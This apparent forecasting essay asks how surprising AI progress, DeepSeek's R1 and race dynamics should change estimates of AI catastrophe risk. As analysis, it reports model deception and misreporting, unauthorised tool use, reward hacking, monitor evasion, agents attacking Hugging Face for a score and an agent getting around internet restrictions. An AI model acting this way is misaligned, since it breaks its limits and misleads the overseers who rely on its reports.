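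Suppose a tester thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model is well aligned, a 30% chance that it is misaligned and usually behaves badly in tests, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned but usually behaves well in them. The chance of a clean test result is 90% in the first and last cases and 20% in the middle one. A clean result then raises the probability that the model is aligned from 60% to 78%. But it also raises the probability that the model is misaligned and usually behaves well in tests from 10% to 13%, which is more than half of the remaining 22% chance of misalignment.

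Tests still catch problems. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to the user. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used external tools and services without asking permission.

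OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions and planned to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, although it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. So the company caught a bad model and had a more acceptable one within two months, which is a success. But alignment had got worse from one version to the next even though the company was working hard on it, so it doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable.

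### Will alignment happen by default?

Some optimists think the usual methods will be enough to align AI. *Alignment By Default*, a 2020 essay, gave about a 10% chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce aligned AI without a special breakthrough. The essay from late 2025 is much more confident. It describes current models as kind and somewhat naive, and notes that developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning without turning them into schemers. On this view, models learn what is good from text, a little training brings out that knowledge, and each aligned model can then help align the next. Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers give some support to the last step.

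Several readers disputed the description of today's models. One complained that they lie to him every day. For example, when he asked a chatbot for quotations from a long document, it couldn't read the file properly and invented quotations that looked like exactly what he wanted. Another reader called this an ordinary mistake, since any invented answer will resemble what the user asked for. Whether or not it intends to deceive, a model that invents convincing evidence when it can't do a task is a poor assistant for alignment research.

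A more fundamental objection is that present models behave well because they are too weak to gain anything by rebelling. The essay replies that they are also too weak to hide such plans, and that nobody has found plans to take over the world in their reasoning. This reply was strong in 2025, but it is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra can control much of its written reasoning and can, on instruction, evade OpenAI's monitors. The essay also argued that heavy reinforcement learning should have produced a lot of reward hacking if the traditional theory were correct, and that it had not. OpenAI's training records from 2026 show reward hacking increasing as that theory predicts.

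The older theory has not done perfectly either. The July agents were after a test score, and the investigators found little sign that they wanted power over people. They behaved more like employees who would do almost anything to meet a target than like conspirators. That is less worrying for today's systems than a secret plot would have been, but far more capable agents could do enormous damage in pursuit of a score. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

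Good behaviour by weak models should therefore change a forecaster's estimate only a little. Suppose a forecaster thinks today's models would have a 90% chance of being friendly if much stronger ones will be easy to align, and a 60% chance if stronger ones will be hard to align. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 50% chance that alignment is easy to 60%. OpenAI itself says, in a report on misaligned behaviour quoted by Engadget, that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

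### What is left of the reduction in risk

Knowledge of human values has held up best of the four features, although the July agents showed that it guarantees little. Models still follow stated goals in most ordinary tasks, but do so less often when a task is impossible or they have learned that cheating is rewarded. Readable reasoning has weakened the most, and models that developers have trained to persist until they succeed no longer lack an obvious drive.

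These judgements change some of the figures in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's calculation. The probabilities Carlsmith gives his four premises multiply to about 10%, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's modest cuts bring this down to 1.9%. Suppose a forecaster keeps their halving of the first premise, from 0.4 to 0.2, because instructions and targeted training often work. The forecaster returns the second to 0.65, because agents have now met a situation in which they did serious unauthorised damage. The third premise depends on people being able to read an agent's plans and stop it. The forecaster thinks there is an even chance that this will still be possible when it matters, and so uses 0.3, halfway between the modest figure and Carlsmith's. The product is about 3.7%, so language models still cut the estimated risk, but by a factor of less than three instead of about five.

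The size of that factor determines whether surprising progress in language models is good or bad news. The table repeats an earlier example, in which the surprise raises the chance that language models reach AGI first from 50% to 80% and the lost preparation time raises every conditional risk by a quarter. The table assumes that other paradigms carry Carlsmith's original risk.

| Forecaster's view of language models | Their risk, before the surprise | Total risk before | Total risk after |
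|---|---|---|---|
| The modest cuts of 2023 still apply | 1.9% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Even chance that reasoning stays readable | 3.7% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning will not stay readable | 4.9% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| No safer than other paradigms | 9.9% | 9.9% | 12.4% |

With these numbers, faster-than-expected progress lowers the total risk only if language models carry less than half the risk of the alternatives. A forecaster who expects the models' reasoning to become unreadable puts their risk at exactly half. Pachocki's findings suggest that the same progress could also move a forecaster down the table, by making the models' reasoning harder to monitor.

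## What should a rival's unexpected release change?

Sometimes progress is surprising because of who made it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it. Forecasters learned that a Chinese company could match o1 a few months later, apparently for very little money, but they learned little about what AI could do, because o1 could already do it. How much the release should raise an estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends mostly on whether close rivals make one another less careful.

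### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek started from V3, a language model it had released in December 2024, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems without human examples of how to reason. It earned its reward for right answers in the required format, regardless of the reasoning it wrote. During training, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer.

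R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in extra stages and rewarded it for keeping to one language. The table compares R1 with o1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
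| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble using o1 from mainland China, so the two models may not have been tested under the same conditions. R1 matched o1 on competition problems but did worse on factual questions.

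The forum essay *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. R1 came out four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. But it wasn't ahead of everyone, since OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December, though it did not release o3 until April.

### The six-million-dollar figure

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's training time at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 at the same rate, according to Guo and colleagues, for a total of about $5.9 million. Many people compared this with the billions that American AI companies spend.

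The comparison sets the cost of one successful training run against whole companies' budgets. DeepSeek said its figure left out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from the same month, cited unconfirmed reports that the company had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number.

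DeepSeek may also have benefited from its rivals' spending. Guo and colleagues found that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they did not include these answers on purpose, but accept that V3 may have learned from them.

The figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for training compute to V3's size and data and got about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported number. So V3's training followed the usual relationship between compute and model size.

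How surprising V3's training cost was depends on what it is compared with. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. Llama performed no better, yet its training took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3's, on superior chips. If training costs fall fourfold a year, they should have fallen by a factor of only 1.8 in five months.

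Amodei compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that costs fall about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a quarter to a third as much by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by enough to roughly halve the expected cost again, so a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 cost about a seventh as much, which is on trend.

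Amodei runs a competitor and would not publish Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders can't check his calculation. But Sonnet is the better comparison, because a forecaster wants to know how V3 compared with the most efficient models at the time. The Llama comparison mostly indicates that Meta had fallen behind on efficiency.

### The reaction

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% as investors reacted to the news, and NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's App Store. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

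Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and that the market had reacted to the wrong model, since R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its chain of thought. A forecaster who had studied V3 in December would have learned little from R1.

If the Sputnik comparison was right, though, R1 could have changed the course of AI development as well as what people knew about it. Sputnik pushed the United States into a race, and developers who think they are in a race may take less care.

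### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

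For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.7, although the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

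Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth 1 more than a loss, so the team gains 0.01. But it also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005.

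The cut is worth making, and the other team has the same reason to make one. Each team has reason to keep cutting until both reach a safety level of 0.5. A win is then worth half as much as at full safety, so the added chance of winning from a further cut is offset by the added risk of disaster. Each team still wins half the time, but half of the wins are now disasters, so both are worse off than if they had stayed at full safety, and neither can fix this alone.

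When nobody knows any team's capability, the equilibrium safety level is μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows all teams' capabilities. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
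|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, the chance of disaster rises with the number of teams, their enmity (e) and how much they know. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.4 gives 60%.

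Extra teams can, however, reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Sharing information can also help when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%.

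These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes one winner, one chance to choose, and an exact trade-off between safety and speed. In practice, customers want models that follow instructions, so some safety work helps a company compete. A badly behaved model can also set a company back, as happened when OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

DeepSeek did face a small version of the trade-off. In its tests on a smaller model, a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but made the model slightly worse at coding. DeepSeek kept the reward, but a company under more pressure might have dropped it, and readable reasoning is one of the main safeguards available for language models.

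### Four things a release can reveal

R1 carried several pieces of news at once, and they don't all have the same effect on the risk.

A smaller lead raises the estimated probability of catastrophe. A developer whose lead shrinks from a year to four months can no longer spend six months on extra testing and still finish first. But DeepSeek's R1 made the lead look smaller than it was. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was new, and Amodei pointed out that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He argued that, for a short time, any company with a strong base model could build something like o1.

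A team's skill lasts longer than a temporarily narrow gap in scores. V3 was good evidence that DeepSeek's engineers were among the best, and so that there were more serious competitors than many people had assumed. In most versions of the race model, more competitors mean a higher risk.

The new competitor's caution also matters. Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's older GPT-4o. DeepSeek adds a filter to its official service, but people who download the model can run it without one and train away its refusals. On the other hand, a strong rival makes it harder for a small group in one country to seize control of the world. Members of Forethought put the probability of such a takeover at 14% to 25%, depending on when AGI arrives. For anyone who counts that as an existential catastrophe, a new competitor's effect on the overall risk is less clear.

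A cheaper method should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe if it is cheaper than the forecaster expected, because it brings AGI closer and lets more people build dangerous systems. DeepSeek's V3 was roughly on the expected cost trend, so this update should have been close to zero. Someone who judged costs by Llama had reason to update more, but as much about Llama's inefficiency as about the future. Publishing the method also helps the leading companies. Amodei expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and spend the savings on training better models, which would speed everyone up and leave the gap between them and DeepSeek much the same.

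**Competitors who learn that they are close.** Here the release itself changes the danger. A forecaster who read about R1 in a confidential memo would have no reason to make this part of the update, because the other companies still wouldn't know about it. In the race model, moving two hostile teams from private to public knowledge raises the risk from 33% to 42%. The real effect was probably smaller, since Anthropic had already noticed V3 in December. Politicians, investors and smaller AI companies had more to learn. DeepSeek's detailed description of its training also showed the smaller companies how to build a similar model.

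### Did chip controls fail?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and R1's release started a debate about whether the restrictions had worked. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the rules might be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently, and that overly broad controls cost American companies sales and do little for American leadership. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concluded more mildly that even effective controls cannot completely stop the countries they target from building near-frontier models.

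Amodei drew the opposite lesson. He thought DeepSeek had not been much shorter of resources than American companies, so the controls could not have been the main reason for its ingenuity. Part of its supply was legal because the first rules allowed the H800 chip, which the US government banned only in October 2023. He also argued that the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that a company can hide $1 billion of purchases, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion is harder.

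DeepSeek's own chief executive gave some support to this view when he said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Both sides could be partly right, since a shortage can push engineers to be more efficient and still leave them with less than they would otherwise have had.

For a risk estimate, the controls' effect on the race matters more than whether they work. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its gap divided by the enmity. If stricter controls widen the gap from 0.4 to 0.5 but resentment of them raises enmity from 0.8 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.5 and the risk doesn't change. Agreements between the governments would aim to lower enmity instead. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk for two teams with public capabilities from 42% to 23%.

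A lead also helps only if the leader uses it to be more careful. In the race model, the leader can't use it for anything else. But Amodei hoped that a temporary American lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems, and a company that uses its extra months to pull further ahead is not using them for testing. His main worry was that China would gain military dominance, which is a different danger from an accident with misaligned AI. A forecaster has to decide whether to count it as a catastrophe.

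### What happened next

Later Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. The table uses scores from the Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Moonshot, another Chinese company, makes the Kimi models.

| Chinese release | Score | A leading US model already available | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 142.2 | o3 (April 2025) | 147.3 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 145.6 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 4.4 |
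| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 157.7 | 6.1 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the differences between these gaps mean little.

Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so this lag is also a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, and its estimate for the period since January 2026 was four. A forum essay, *How far behind are open models?*, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. American companies also have unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best systems is probably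 larger than any of these figures.

Chinese companies have kept up with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10^25, though it calls the second figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 arrived less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute. This is what we would expect if the controls limit Chinese training runs but better methods, including some learned from American models, make up much of the difference.

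The lag on hacking tasks matters more for misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warns that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

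Two later results about the gap are less alarming. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber tests. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at attacking software, though ahead of GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, and GLM-5.3 is already dangerous enough to matter. Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

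These results count against the boldest predictions on both sides. Amodei expected the period when several companies could build good reasoning models to end quickly, as everyone spent more on reinforcement learning. Fifteen months later, Chinese companies were still only a few months behind on general tests. People who thought R1 had ended American leadership were also wrong, at least through the spring of 2026, when the general scores above end. Amodei's larger claim, about who will have millions of chips by the end of 2027, is still open.

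It is harder to tell whether R1 made American companies hurry. They have released models quickly. After GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI released five more numbered versions by late April 2026, about one every seven weeks. But its closest rivals were American. Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within a week of each other in November 2025, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 in December. With that much competition at home, these companies would probably have hurried without DeepSeek. A fast schedule also doesn't prove carelessness. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, when open-weight models were only months behind, so caution is still possible with a short lead, though harder.

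### How much R1 should have moved an estimate

Because R1's cost was on trend, its release was mostly evidence about how close the race will be when AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster thinks a release like R1 was three times as likely if Chinese developers will be a few months behind at that point as if they will be a year or more behind. The table applies Bayes' rule to three starting beliefs and shows two views of how much a close race adds to the risk. All the figures are invented.

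| Chance of a close race before R1 | Chance after R1 | Rise in total risk if a close race adds 5 points | Rise if it adds 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 75% | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 80% | 92% | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

The rise is at most about 4 points, whatever the starting belief. Fifteen points is a high figure for the effect of a close race, given that Scott Alexander estimates a difference of only 20 points between an excellent, unhurried alignment team and a mediocre, rushed one. The forecaster who starts at 50% and thinks a close race adds 5 points should have raised their estimate by about one point in January 2025. They might add a fraction of a point because other companies learned from R1 how close they were, and because anyone could download it.

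A larger jump was reasonable only for someone who had believed that Chinese companies were years behind and that a close race is very dangerous, and who thought R1 was much stronger evidence than a likelihood ratio of three. Even that person could correct their estimate later, because the evidence since then has been better than R1. Chinese models have arrived a few months behind American ones for nearly two years, which is a good reason to be almost certain that the race is close. For a forecaster who started with a 50% probability that the race was close, becoming certain adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if a close race adds 5, and 7.5 if it adds 15.

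A future release would justify a bigger update than R1 did if a rival took the lead outright, or if an American company dropped a planned safety test in response and said so. The second event would be direct evidence of the behaviour the race model assumes, which R1 did not provide.

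## Does being surprised show that AI is hard to anticipate and govern?

A forecaster can learn about costs, methods or rivals from one surprise like R1, but repeated surprises suggest a broader problem with forecasting. If informed people keep misjudging how fast AI improves, they may also be misjudging how dangerous it is, and governments that write rules for the systems they expect will have to apply them to different ones. Altman made a similar point when he told Axios that models are developing faster than humans can anticipate and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

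The argument combines two claims, that AI is unpredictable and that institutions respond to it too slowly. Either could be true without the other, since a legislature can be too slow to regulate a technology that everyone predicted correctly, and a quick regulator might handle one that nobody predicted.

### Surprise as evidence of unpredictability

A surprise counts against the models of AI progress that gave it a low probability. Whether it also suggests that AI is unpredictable depends on which other models the forecaster was considering. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a forecaster who considers three models and then sees a year of startling results.

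| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of such a year if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI follows a steady, slow trend | 50% | 2% | 8% |
| AI follows a steady, fast trend | 20% | 40% | 67% |
| AI progress is unpredictable | 30% | 10% | 25% |

The forecaster had given such a year only a 12% chance, so it surprised them. Yet it leaves them less inclined to think AI is unpredictable, because the fast trend explains the year better. If they had never considered the fast trend and had started with 70% on the slow trend and 30% on unpredictability, the same year would have raised their probability of unpredictability to 68%.

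When AI progress surprises most people, somebody usually had a better model. In the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was alarming many people, one forum writer said that the capabilities he was seeing were almost exactly on trend for a scenario he had already published, in which AI takes over in 2027. Unlike most of his readers, he had no reason to become less sure of his model.

Forecasters also can't expect new evidence, on average, to move their view of how predictable AI is in one direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is hard to predict, in which case they will miss badly in 30% of years, and a 70% chance that it is fairly predictable, in which case they will miss badly in 5% of years. A bad miss should raise their probability that AI is hard to predict from 30% to 72%, and a year that goes roughly as forecast should lower it from 30% to 24%. Many people raise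 their estimate after a bad miss but forget to lower it after a year that goes roughly as forecast.

### Errors about speed and errors about danger

Most of the famous misjudgements concern how soon AI would pass some test. The danger depends on other things, such as what the models will do when nobody is checking and whether anyone can stop them. In November 2026, for example, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as the blogger Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the proof as one of two things that spooked many people in the industry. The proof is good evidence about when AI will be able to do difficult research, but almost no evidence about whether that AI will be aligned.

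Researchers have also predicted the kinds of danger better than their timing. Axios lists what an AI would need to get better at before people could lose control of it, including hiding its actions, evading oversight and getting into real-world systems. People who study AI risk have discussed these abilities for years, and the failures of 2026, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, showed early and limited forms of them.

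In early December, American security agencies issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz thought the details were still unclear but concluded that AI will gain abilities people had not considered. He argued that planning only for a list of expected abilities starts from a bad premise.

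A surprise about danger itself is stronger evidence than anything inferred from the speed of progress. An investigator of the July attack said it had surprised her, even though she had spent years thinking about how AI might misbehave. Surprises about danger can also be reassuring. In 2023, a member of another forum lowered his probability of doom from about 30% to about 25% because governments had taken AI seriously after GPT-4, which he had not expected. GPT-4's abilities had mostly not surprised him.

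### When wider uncertainty raises an estimate

If a forecaster concludes that they understand the danger less well than they thought, whether their estimate of the probability of catastrophe should rise depends on where it started. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if AI is more dangerous than the safeguards can handle, and the forecaster's uncertainty about the size of that gap follows a bell curve. Widening the curve without moving its centre raises an estimate that started below 50% and lowers one that started above 50%.

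| Starting estimate | Curve a quarter wider | Curve twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% |
| 10% | 15% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 85% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 97% |

In this model, wider uncertainty moves every estimate towards 50%. Low estimates rise because disaster is far out in the tail of the curve, and the tail grows most when the curve widens. High estimates fall because the good outcomes are in the tail instead. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% implies as much certainty about the future as an estimate of 0.01% would.

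Carlsmith argues that someone who assigns catastrophe a very small probability should be very confident that they will never end up worried about it. He thinks that confidence is hard to justify if they have already been wrong several times about what AI would be able to do.

A surprise about speed probably justifies a revision closer to the middle column than to the last, because only part of the error about speed carries over to questions about danger. That revision would triple a 1% estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but only to 3%, and would raise a 10% estimate to 15%.

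Greater uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can raise the estimated risk of catastrophe even if the expected date stays the same. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI around 2040, with two chances in three that it comes within five years of that date. They put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if AGI arrives before 2030, 20% if it arrives between 2030 and 2050, and 15% if it arrives later, for a total of about 20%. If they widen the range from five years to ten, arrival before 2030 and arrival after 2050 become more likely by the same amount, and the total rises to 22% because the early dates add more risk than the late dates remove. If the risk after 2050 were zero, the two effects would cancel exactly.

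### The evidence dilemma

The standard version of the claim about slow institutions is the "evidence dilemma", which the International AI Safety Report described in its first full edition in January 2025. The report is a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If governments act before they have good evidence about a danger, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, the danger may arrive before they have any protection, because AI abilities can appear quickly.

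Fast progress makes the dilemma worse because it leaves governments less time to gather evidence, while making a law takes as long as before. Suppose a government needs three years to write, pass and start enforcing a law, and expects dangerous AI in six. It can spend three years gathering evidence first. If the expected date moves to four years away, the government can spend only one. If the date moves to two years away, even a government that starts today will be a year late.

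### Laws that take years

The European Union's AI Act is the longest-running example of lawmakers adjusting to unexpected AI progress. The European Commission's first draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring. ChatGPT, which people could use for nearly anything, appeared while legislators were still discussing the draft, and they had to add duties for general-purpose models.

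| Event | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 19 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 52 |
| Original date for duties on high-risk uses | August 2026 | 64 |
| New dates for duties on high-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028 | 80 and 88 |

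The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amending law that set the new dates took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so legislators were able to add some rules quickly while postponing others.

This case is better evidence that regulation is slow than that AI is unpredictable. ChatGPT surprised the drafters, but they adjusted the text within about a year. The Commission sought the later delay largely because the technical standards for companies weren't ready, which would have been a problem however fast AI was improving. Even at METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of task that AI can complete would double 11 times between the proposal and December 2027.

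California was quicker, probably in part because its law, SB 53, requires much less than the European one. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January.

### Tests that wear out

Regulators need tests that last if they want to act on what a model can do rather than on how much compute its developer used. Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The test lasted 14 months, while the AI Act took nearly three times as long to get from proposal to law.

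Some tests stop being useful because they were flawed. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs on which DeepSeek compared R1 with o1. In February 2026, OpenAI said the test no longer measured coding ability well. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and at least 59% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. A regulator who had based a limit on this score would have had to rewrite it within 18 months.

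In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, which Kahn describes as a possible key to coordinating a slowdown. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had fallen over time and asked other companies to do the same.

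Perplexity isn't based on a fixed set of problems that models can eventually solve, so it should remain useful for longer than an ordinary test. But it describes a model at the end of pre-training, and OpenAI made GPT-5 more capable than GPT-4.5 mainly through later training. A limit on perplexity alone would push developers towards the kinds of progress it doesn't measure. Companies would also have to agree on the same sample of text.

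### When progress provokes caution

Fast progress can also make people more careful, which works against the effects described above. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. The next month he explained that he would probably not have signed it a year earlier and had changed his mind because of "an unexpected acceleration" (quoted in Matuschak, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*).

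The forum writer with the 2027 scenario revised his estimate that spring. His reasons included the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, a better public reception for the letter than he had expected, and the large AI companies' talk of regulation. He thought it had become less likely that companies would keep governments convinced there was nothing to worry about until it was too late. Someone who replied agreed that events were going better than his median prediction but had become more pessimistic, because he had been counting on futures in which AI stalled or people handled it especially well, and those were becoming less likely too. The first writer answered that he had given up on those futures by 2021.

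An example with invented numbers can reproduce their disagreement. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if society responds to AI competently, 30% if it responds clumsily, and 60% if it denies the problem. Then the news shows that the response will be clumsy.

| | Competent | Clumsy | Denial | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected little of society | 5% | 60% | 35% | 39% | 30% |
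| Expected a lot of society | 40% | 55% | 5% | 22% | 30% |

Whether the reaction to fast AI should reassure a forecaster depends on how good a reaction they had already expected. Two people can therefore read the same news and correctly update in different directions.

The reaction in 2026 was much larger than in 2023. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models from every company, and in August the White House was planning to vet such models before release. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published the same month, Siegler (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, though he noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down.

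OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after another agent got around the restrictions on its internet access. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the interruption was short.

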